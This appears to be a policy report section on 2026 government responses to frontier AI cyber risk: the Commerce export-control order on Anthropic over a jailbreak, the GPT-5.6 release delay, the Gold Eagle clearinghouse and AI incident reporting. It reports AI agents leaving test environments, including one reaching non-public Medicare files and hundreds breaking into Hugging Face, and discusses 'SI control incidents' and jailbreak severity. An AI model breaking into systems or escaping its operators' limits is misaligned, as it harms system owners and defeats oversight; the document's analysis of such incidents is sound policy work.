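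On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of US organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the listed organisations as ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

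Anthropic also published a longer list of commitments. It will give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with engineers available to help. It will also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. Testers had wanted much of this for years. But the commitments were not voluntary in the usual sense, because the company was negotiating while its best products were off the market.

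### The legal instrument

Export controls normally work through published lists. A company checks whether a list covers its product and, if so, applies for a licence before exporting it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

BIS can also privately tell a single company, through an "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually requires. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

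The letter to Anthropic cited two sources of authority. One was a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

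The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the fear of foreign military intelligence has some factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do. But the regulation names particular countries, while the order applied to foreigners from every country, which the firm calls unprecedented. Commerce could reply that a ban on a few countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Canada under a false name. That would be a reason for Anthropic to check its users' identities more carefully, and perhaps for a temporary ban while it learned how.

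The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. Suppose a Canadian engineer works at Anthropic's San Francisco office on a temporary visa. If a colleague shows her controlled technology, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule doesn't count permanent residents as foreign persons. Rozenshtein points out that this kind of control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

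### Whether using a model over the internet is an export

Export law fits the Canadian engineer's case fairly well, because the engineer may work directly with the model's weights, which are the technology itself. A customer in Toronto only types a question and reads the answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The order can lawfully cover the customer only if using the model also counts as receiving something that the law controls.

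The government has two plausible arguments that it does. The first is that some of the model's answers, which do cross the border, may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item they cover, and those items could include software for cyberattacks. If Fable explains how to build such software, the explanation may fit that definition. Rozenshtein thinks this argument could support a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters cannot be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could be.

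The second argument concerns distillation, in which somebody sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Distillation can transfer some of the original model's ability abroad without its weights leaving the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this.

However, BIS said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not count as a release of it.

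The rules on ordinary software also weaken the distillation argument. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which computers run. An engineer can recover some of the source code from the object code, with difficulty, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of this recovery does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make model access one either.

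The argument about the models' answers has a different weakness, because Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any dangerous answers or the controlled items those answers would help someone make.

Congress has also treated remote access as a gap in the law. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill had not become law as of November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt, so the bill doesn't prove that BIS lacks the power. But BIS supported the bill, which makes it harder to argue that it was unnecessary.

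On balance, the government had a reasonable case for controlling access to the weights, but its case for controlling every foreign customer's use of the model was poor. A narrower order, aimed at answers that help with cyberattacks, would have been easier to defend.

BIS has since claimed more power over remote services. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts which chips data centres abroad may use to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule concerns rented computing power, so it does not settle whether someone who queries a hosted model has received an export. It also formally removed a Biden-era control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government has given up its clearest listed control on a model but kept the much more doubtful theory it used against Anthropic.

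### Review by other agencies, Congress and the courts

No other department had to approve the order, even though it could stop a product used around the world. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, even for a single shipment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that an "is informed" letter requires no such review, according to S&P Global (2026).

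Kessler also denied that a phone call had prompted the letter. He said Commerce had evaluated the risks itself, and that CAISI was the part of the department responsible for such assessments. Transformer had found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Both accounts could be true if CAISI assessed the model and senior officials largely disregarded its assessment, but Commerce has not published anything that would show whether this happened.

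When asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Six weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

Four House members, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions and requested a reply by 26 June. They asked which evaluations supported the order, whether other models had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had first given the company a chance to fix the problem and, if so, how long it had allowed. The answer would help outsiders judge Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused.

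The 2018 Act also requires interagency consultation and public notice in identifying emerging technologies. The members asked whether Commerce had followed this process and, if not, why the department thought it could skip it. Kessler's answer about "is informed" letters does not fully address their question, because Lutnick had relied on the Act's emerging-technology provision as well as the regulation on military intelligence.

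Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, filed the lawsuit on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the order went beyond "every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any decision of great economic or political importance. According to Rasser, the Supreme Court had relied on the doctrine in February when it struck down Trump's emergency tariffs.

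Legion dropped the case after it regained access to the model. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reported the dismissal on 31 July. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, so Commerce could issue the same kind of order again. A future challenge may also end without a ruling, since a shutdown of a few weeks can do great damage and still end before a court rules.

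### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

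OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners on 26 June. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). He wrote publicly that he did not object to extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers", as CNA reported. The company said in its announcement that the process kept OpenAI's best tools from cyber defenders and should not become the long-term default.

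The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If the changes closed serious gaps, the delay was probably justified. But neither OpenAI nor the government has said publicly what the changes were, and the company had already spent several weeks looking for weaknesses before the limited release.

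Delaying a launch does much less damage than withdrawing a product that customers have already built their work around. OpenAI's partners also got a head start on fixing their own systems. But a request gives a court less to review than an order does. Lutnick's letter cited its legal authorities, so lawyers could challenge them. A company left off OpenAI's list had no published criteria to point to and no obvious way to appeal.

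OpenAI must have considered the order against Anthropic, but that may not be why it agreed. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut down its models. OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary.

### The case for the order and the case against it

The model was already on sale when Commerce acted. If the bypass worked as officials feared, anyone with an account could have used it that weekend, and the government couldn't have undone a break-in afterwards. A new regulation would have taken months and a new law longer. If Sacks is right, officials had already tried persuasion. A senior official blamed the outcome on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The restriction was reversible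 and ended after 18 days, with a better filter and more access for government testers.

Commerce's argument that it had no other tool is only partly convincing. Congress had not given it a power designed for unsafe AI models, but the letter could have been narrower. On 26 June, Lutnick relied on the same legal authority to let named organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. He could have made those exceptions on 12 June, which would have kept the model available to defenders and to the engineers working on the fix.

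Critics object most strongly to the lack of a standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration created a licensing system with no formal tests or agreed thresholds for deciding which models are too dangerous. Developers could not tell from the letter how strong their safeguards had to be. Anthropic said that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially stop all new frontier releases if the same rule applied to everyone. This is probably right, since testers keep finding jailbreaks in even the best-defended models.

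The administration's explanations also differed. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, and Sacks described a jailbreak. According to Transformer, another official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. These concerns could all be genuine, but they require different remedies. A developer can fix a jailbreak but can do little to speed up federal agencies' repairs to their own systems.

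Outsiders also cannot rule out a political motive. The administration was already feuding with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein reported on 15 June that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The request to OpenAI ten days later is evidence that officials' concern about such abilities extended beyond Anthropic. OpenAI got a negotiated delay rather than a shutdown like Anthropic's, but it had not yet released its model and had accepted the government's request.

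The order also hurt people who defend computer systems. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that organisations using Mythos 5 for defence lost access to it for two weeks, and that allied countries' cyber defences also suffered. Legion told the court that losing Fable threatened its survival.

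A letter to Anthropic could not affect models that other companies had already released. Kimi K2.7 performed the tasks in Amazon's report, so an attacker could still get the same help from it. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that governments have mostly left open models out of export controls because nobody can contain the weights after publication. The order makes more sense if officials feared that the bypass would expose abilities that only Mythos-class models had. Open models were still months behind at long attacks, so a shutdown could have given defenders some time, and more if they had been able to use Mythos 5 themselves.

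### Remedies between doing nothing and a shutdown

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation, proposes matching the government's response to the seriousness of the finding:

| Finding | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | The developer fixes it and monitors for misuse |
| Moderate help with misuse | Release on conditions, with narrower access and more detailed logs |
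| A high-risk ability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required fix |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other agencies |

Under his plan, an independent agency built on CAISI would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim. It could then issue a temporary order, but would have to get the finding independently confirmed and publish a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Congress would have to pass a law creating this power, and companies could challenge its use in court.

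Seventy-two hours is very little time to evaluate a frontier model, but Rasser argues that the agency would need to check only one new claim because it would already have tested the model before release. This seems feasible in a case like Fable's, where government testers had examined the model in the weeks before its launch.

The difficult part is deciding how serious a finding is. In June, Anthropic would have put Amazon's jailbreak in the first row of the table, while Sacks's description of it fits the third or fourth. Testers could have narrowed the disagreement by collecting software flaws that Fable could find with its safeguards off but weaker models could not, then testing whether Amazon's technique got Fable to find them with the safeguards on. If the technique worked on many of the flaws, a temporary restriction would have been reasonable. If they tested 60 flaws and the technique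 failed on all of them, its true success rate on similar flaws would probably be below about 6 per cent, and Anthropic could have kept Fable on sale while it trained the new filter.

Anthropic's proposed severity scale would help officials describe such a result. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. But asking a model to read a program and fix its flaws sounds easy to do and easy to think of, which would raise the last two scores. Anthropic's June proposal had no rule for combining the four scores, so two people could agree on all of them and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale. A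 government that adopted it would need to decide for itself which scores justify which response.

Commerce could use its existing powers more fairly without waiting for Congress. The law firm Mayer Brown suggests that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could publish a control in a temporary category of its export list, setting out the technical features that concern the bureau. Every developer would then face the same rule and could test its model for those features before launch. However, this would not settle the legal question about remote access, and attackers could also read the published list.

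All these remedies depend on the developer being able to change the filters, check the logs or remove a customer. The developer of an open model loses that control at release, so the government has to choose its response before then.

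## Preparing for AI-enabled attacks and incidents

A government can restrict a model only if it knows the model is dangerous and can reach the company that runs it. It can do little about an open model that criminals have retrained or a stolen copy of a closed one. It also may not learn that an agent has left its test environment until the damage is done. Some attacks will therefore succeed even if all the testing works. Officials can limit the harm by repairing their own systems, giving defenders powerful models early, learning of incidents quickly and rehearsing who decides what.

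Japan AISI, the country's testing body, bases its guidance on the premise that "incidents are inevitable". It warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down far more than it needs to.

### Repairing government systems

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, best known for its voluntary review of frontier models, also directed agencies to strengthen their cyber defences within 30 or 60 days. The public evidence on whether they met the deadlines is uneven.

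| Task | Due | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Directives on the defence of civilian federal systems | 2 July 2026 | CISA issued one by 11 June |
| A clearinghouse for software flaws | 2 July | Announced on 14 July as already running |
| Priority for defending military and national security systems | 2 July | No published result to check |
| A search for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | 2 July | No known announcement |
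| Classified hacking tests and a voluntary review framework | 1 August | The unpublished framework is dated 31 July |
| More routes into federal cybersecurity jobs | 1 August | No known announcement |

CISA, the agency that protects civilian federal networks, acted first. Its directive requires agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026). These are flaws in exposed systems that attackers already exploit, can exploit automatically and can use to take full control. CISA issued the directive within nine days of the order, so it had probably drafted much of the directive beforehand. It gave agencies 180 days, until early December, to meet the new time limits.

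The order also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including powerful AI models where appropriate. The directive does not provide this help, because it binds only federal civilian agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on agencies' existing funds, so it is unclear who would pay for the extra help.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time government takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots with frontier models also helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Attackers may never have been able to use some of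 these vulnerabilities.

Eight days is a large improvement but may still be too slow. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that attackers can now use AI to write an exploit for a new flaw within minutes. It also cites the security firm Mandiant, which found in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits. If a British department took eight days to install a patch that arrived after that average delay, attackers would have about 15 days to use the flaw, down from 57 under the old repair time. This is only a rough illustration, because the figures come from different sets of flaws. The department can't shorten the first seven days by working faster, because no patch exists yet, so someone has to find the flaw before attackers do.

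Much of the other advice is familiar. The NSA tells organisations to keep a list of what is on their networks, require more than a password to log in, and install patches, according to Executive Gov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). In August the NSA and other agencies had warned that attackers were using AI-generated code to scout industrial controllers made by Siemens. Power and water companies often run such equipment for decades and can't always patch it, so they may have to disconnect it from the internet instead.

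### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Suppose three banks and a power company each use a frontier model to scan the same piece of free software, and all four find the same flaw. The volunteers who maintain the software get four reports, perhaps among hundreds of false ones. A clearinghouse could confirm the flaw, merge the reports into one, help write a patch and tell everyone who uses the software.

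The Trump administration calls its clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities Gold Eagle, and the Treasury runs it with CISA and the Defense Department. Trump's order told the Treasury to form the clearinghouse by 2 July. Officials announced it on 14 July, but the Treasury may have met the deadline, because the order didn't require an announcement and The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as "already operative" by then. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators that an earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

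It is much harder to tell whether Gold Eagle works. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the program was taking in and ranking flaws from across industry, but gave no numbers. Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that officials also declined to name the companies taking part. Anthropic has said it will participate, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

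Security experts disagree about whether the government should coordinate how software flaws are found and reported. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, thinks private firms already do this well and that Congress gave the government's part of the job to CISA, which he wants the government to restaff. Several industry groups have set up their own coordination projects. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on the disclosure of software flaws, thinks a clearinghouse that checks and merges reports would be valuable. But she doubts it can coordinate scanning, since researchers around the world will keep scanning what they like and reporting directly to the people who maintain the software.

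She also doubts that Gold Eagle has enough staff. Reports go through a system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and she thinks the institute's coordination team has too few analysts for a programme of this size. Reports could then wait for weeks while the system accumulated details of unfixed flaws, which would make it a very attractive target for a hostile state.

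Companies also choose whether to contribute, and GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that experts think the clearinghouse's success depends on whether they do. A bank, for example, may hesitate to report a flaw in its own software for fear of being sued. Gold Eagle relies on an existing information-sharing law to limit that liability.

The government seems best placed to advise on priorities. It knows which industries foreign intelligence services are targeting, so it can tell a water company which of 50 patches to install first. Moussouris wants officials to record a baseline now, because otherwise nobody will know later whether the programme helped. The most useful figures would be the days from a report to a patch and from the patch to its installation, since Gold Eagle could shorten the first without shortening the second.

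### Giving defenders a head start

Early access to a model helps trusted partners more if their head start over the public is long compared with the time they take to make repairs.

OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before its general release in July. In that time, an organisation that takes eight days to fix a flaw could fix any it found in the first five days. An organisation that takes 50 days could not fix any before the release, though it would know where it was exposed.

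The order, as published in the Federal Register, limits the government's time with a model but guarantees partners no set amount of time. David Sacks called cutting the government's time from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because developers could fit the review into their normal launch preparations. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports his view that the review should cover only models with a real jump in hacking ability. That is a sensible way to limit the burden on developers, but nobody appears to have based the defenders' time with a model on how long they need.

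Large banks and technology companies can make the best use of a head start, because they employ people who can read the results and change the software. A small utility may have only one technician, so it probably needs someone else to run the model and send it a short list of repairs. The British government has decided to fund something closer to this second approach.

### Britain's October Budget

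The Budget included £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will use AI to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will go to a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents in cyber defence. HM Treasury says £25 million of that is a fund for British companies. The money for the Centre and the Shield is in addition to the extra money for AISI.

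If NERV finds flaws faster than hospitals and power companies can fix them, it will mostly produce a longer list of unfixed flaws. The government could avoid this by reporting how many of the flaws the centre finds are still open after a month. The opposition called the wider package a "shopping list of projects" without a clear strategy, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. The government could answer this complaint more easily if it published a target for each project.

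The Treasury also announced £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The other £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against priority pathogens. The case for this spending doesn't depend on how much models help novices, because early detection and vaccines also work against natural outbreaks.

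LBC reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also backing the lab with up to £200 million. The Treasury specifies that this is in credits for using AI models, not cash. The credits may be very useful for research, but they can't pay for laboratory equipment or nurses to collect samples. They also give the lab a reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models another part of government is testing.

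### The PHP flaws of 22 October

On 22 October 2026, serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites, led to disruption around the world and a rush to fix them. OpenAI's technology had found the flaws, and experts from the NCSC worked with the company to contain the effects. Thirty-two British government services temporarily went offline, according to LBC.

Ideally, the software's maintainers would prepare a patch in secret, and the largest users would install it before most attackers knew about the flaw. The system fell short of this, since the government was still repairing its services when the disruption began. The warning was still worth having, because if a defender's tool had not found the flaws, an attacker's might have, and officials would have learned about them from the victims.

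Going offline may even have been the right decision. If an attacker can write an exploit within minutes, a department that needs a day to install and test a patch can protect its data in the meantime by switching off the service. The public can reasonably go without an online tax form for a day, but losing an ambulance booking system for that long would do much more harm.

The figure of 32 is hard to interpret without knowing how many government services use PHP. If there are 2,000, officials kept more than 98 per cent of them running, but if there are 40, the defences failed for 80 per cent of them. A proper review would also establish when OpenAI found the flaws, when it told PHP's maintainers and the NCSC, and whether anyone broke into a government system before the repair. Gold Eagle exists to handle this kind of event, so the Treasury should be able to say what it did that week.

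### What counts as an AI incident

If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's systems, the hospital can report it as an ordinary cyberattack. Existing reporting rules fit less well when a developer's own agent breaks into a system during a test, because there is no criminal and the developer may be the only one who knows about it.

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, three days after his executive order. It mainly aims to get military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft. These could include intelligence sharing, joint attack exercises and help with vetting staff. By the same date, officials were to start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government could call on when needed, for example in an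 emergency.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines "AI incident response", but none of the tasks in its published text uses the term, though a classified annex may. The definition covers AI systems that malfunction, lose data or come under attack, so it would not clearly include an AI agent that breaks into someone else's computers without malfunctioning.

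On 16 October, three American agencies, CAISI, the NSA and CISA, addressed that case by publishing ten voluntary practices for developers that train and test agents. The agencies use the term "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) for an event in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and compromises the limits its operator set. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident, according to the National Law Review.

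If an outsider tricks an agent into stealing files, the practices treat the theft as instructed, so it isn't mainly a control incident. This keeps ordinary attacks out of the count of control incidents, but a developer may not know for weeks whether its agent was tricked. It would be safer for developers to report an incident before classifying it.

The practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Developers should limit what an agent can reach and watch what it does. If something goes wrong, they should stop the agent, keep the evidence, and restart only after checking that the controls work. They should then tell the people affected and meet any legal duty to report. The agencies also ask them to share details of incidents and near misses voluntarily with CAISI and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds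 that developers should inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", a phrase that companies could interpret loosely.

The work began well before the summer's breaches. Trump's AI Action Plan called for it in July 2025, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, according to Executive Gov. The government took 15 months to get from the plan to the practices, and the best-known incidents happened in that time.

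Britain announced its plans four days earlier, on 12 October. The government will consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to deal with AI systems that escape human control. It will also consider how organisations should identify and report serious incidents and near misses. The Cabinet Office has promised only to "explore" changes and work out the details with MPs, experts and the operators who would have to carry them out, although Muncaster reports that amendments are coming.

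If only essential services had to report incidents, some break-ins by AI agents would go unreported. A hospital, for example, can report only what it has noticed, and only the agents' developer can search their records for a break-in the hospital missed.

### The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files through the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

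Detection took most of that time. OpenAI learned of the access in August, at least 44 days after it happened. The government heard between 10 and 40 days later, depending on when in August the company found out. If a law had required OpenAI to tell Australia within three days of discovery, the government would have heard between 7 and 37 days sooner, but still at least 47 days after the access.

The delay after discovery is harder to excuse. The owner of the files needs to know that somebody has gained access to them, because it may have to protect patients or stop others from getting in the same way. The first message can include little else, since the company may need a few days to work out what its agent did and an early report can be wrong.

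The order of events was different at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July during a test of their hacking ability. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish that its agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, four days later, according to the technical report it published in August.

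Hugging Face needed OpenAI to explain what the agents had reached and whether any were still active. Hugging Face's customers needed to know whether their files were at risk. The government needed to know about the incident because the same agents might be attacking other companies, and because officials would at first have had to consider whether a hostile state was behind it.

American law did little to settle who had to report to whom. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies in critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents, but in September 2026 CISA was still working on the final rule, according to SC Media's *One report, many missions*. The law also puts the duty to report on the victim. Hugging Face, the victim, had the evidence of the break-in, while OpenAI had the records of what its agents were doing. Officials could have connected the two sooner if both companies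 had reported to the same place, and if OpenAI had done so as soon as it saw agents outside their test environment.

If the October practices had existed in June, OpenAI would have been asked to inform both victims and anyone whose systems the agents had used along the way. But the two agencies listed in the practices for voluntary reports are American, so Australia would have depended on OpenAI to inform it or on the US government to pass the report along.

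### Deciding who acts

In May, CISA, the agency that other organisations are supposed to call about cyber incidents, was unprepared for one of its own. A researcher at the security company GitGuardian found some of CISA's cloud access keys and other internal information in a public code repository. Nine emails went unanswered, and CISA found out only when a reporter called. The agency later admitted that its reporting channels were unclear and that it had to write a plan for this kind of incident while responding to it, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Replacing the keys also took longer than expected. CISA deserves credit for publishing this account.

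An incident with an AI agent would leave less time for such mistakes. The British government expects a major one to move faster and spread wider than the emergencies it has planned for, and has asked the NCSC and AISI to work out how to respond. One reason is that an agent may hold passwords and permissions for several services, so disconnecting one computer may not stop it, according to the NIST workshop findings reported in Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

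Suppose an American developer's AI agent is moving through a British hospital's network at two in the morning. The hospital can disconnect its computers, but that might interrupt treatment. The developer can stop the model if someone reaches an engineer with the authority to do so. The National Cyber Security Centre can warn other hospitals, but it needs to know what they should look for. A rehearsal would show whether all three have working phone numbers for one another, and whether the person who answers is allowed to make the decision.

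Governments and AI suppliers need to agree on some decisions before an incident, including who can shut down a military AI system. Trump's memorandum tells agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. The aim is understandable, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a system during a conflict, but the developer may also be the first to notice the system misbehaving. The contract should therefore name an official who can approve a shutdown at any hour.

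Rehearsals can be short and inexpensive. At the NIST workshop, In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, presented a 60-minute role-play in which participants respond to a fictional AI system that has gone wrong (In-Q-Tel, 2026). An hour is enough to reveal confusion about who is in charge, such as two departments each thinking the other is. A full exercise would also have to involve developers and allied governments. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which will also need testing before an emergency.

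### Whether voluntary reporting can work

Critics of voluntary schemes argue that a company will keep quiet when the news is embarrassing, which is often when others most need to hear it. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told Bessent in June that relying on a "voluntary regime" would put banks and national security at risk. His objection concerned the clearinghouse, but it applies at least as well to incident reports, since a company can look good by reporting a flaw in someone else's software but not by reporting that its own agent has broken into a health service.

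Bessent replied that the order strikes "a very good balance between innovation and safety" and that he was in contact with all the main AI developers. Government documents suggest a case for voluntary incident reports, though officials have not made it publicly in detail. Slides from NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish formally notifying a government body of a qualifying incident from the continuous exchange of lessons among companies, researchers and officials. That exchange depends on people volunteering what they know. Because a near miss harms nobody, a company could easily argue that a legal definition doesn't cover it. Engineers may be more willing to describe a near miss if their report can't be used as evidence against them.

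This is a good argument for keeping near-miss reports voluntary, at least while the definitions are new. It is much weaker for incidents in which an agent has entered somebody else's system, because the owner has a claim to know about it even if the developer is unwilling to share lessons. Laws in California and elsewhere already require developers to report some serious incidents.

Both kinds of scheme depend on companies noticing incidents. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that a compulsory regime will have an impact only if companies also monitor what their agents are doing. She gave the Medicare incident as an example, and its dates confirm that it took months to detect and disclose. A strict reporting law with no duty to monitor could even give companies a reason to look less closely.

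A public record of incidents could test these arguments. For each incident, it would include the dates when the incident began, when the developer, the affected party and the government each learned of it, and when the agent stopped. It would also include who noticed first and whether the law required a report. If developers with a legal duty to report do so much sooner after discovery than those without one, that would support the critics' case for mandatory reporting. If both groups report promptly but discover incidents months late, governments should concentrate on monitoring.

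The record would still omit unreported incidents, but independent auditors could estimate their number by searching a random sample of agents' logs. Suppose developers report 30 incidents in a year, and the auditors find 20 in their sample, of which developers had reported 15. That suggests developers report about 75 per cent of incidents, so the true total is about 40. With only 20 incidents in the sample, the reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 per cent, and the total from about 33 to 59. Even so, the estimate would show whether underreporting is common. The auditors would have to choose the logs themselves, because a company could leave the most damaging ones out of the sample.

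## Writing legal duties for developers

The British and American governments get most of what they know about frontier models from developers that share it voluntarily and could stop doing so. A law can require some of this sharing. Its drafters have to decide which companies it covers, what those companies must do, who checks that they comply, and whether anyone may block a model's release. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that differ on these points. Britain and the United States have the most experienced government testers, but neither has a general national law on frontier models.

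### The choices in a frontier AI law

Legislators usually identify frontier developers by the computing power used to train their models, sometimes with a revenue test as well. A fixed compute threshold goes out of date, so it helps if an official can bring a model under the law even when it falls below the threshold.

The lightest duty is to publish a plan for dealing with serious risks. Outsiders can then compare a company's actions with its plan. But a company can make this duty nearly worthless by writing a vague plan, and a law that requires it to follow the plan gives it another reason to be vague.

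A duty to test produces better evidence, but the company still chooses the tests unless the law lets somebody else run them. The usefulness of a duty to report incidents depends on how the law defines an incident and how soon the company must report it. If the law covers only incidents that injure people, a developer may not have to report that its AI agent copied a hospital's files. An audit lets an outsider read records that the public will never see, though an auditor whom the company picks and pays may go easy on it to keep the work.

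These duties mainly produce information. An official who reads an alarming report but has no power to act on it can complain publicly or look for another law that might apply, as the US Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026. Drafters who include a power to stop a release must decide what evidence it requires, how long a ban lasts and who hears appeals.

### Three laws compared

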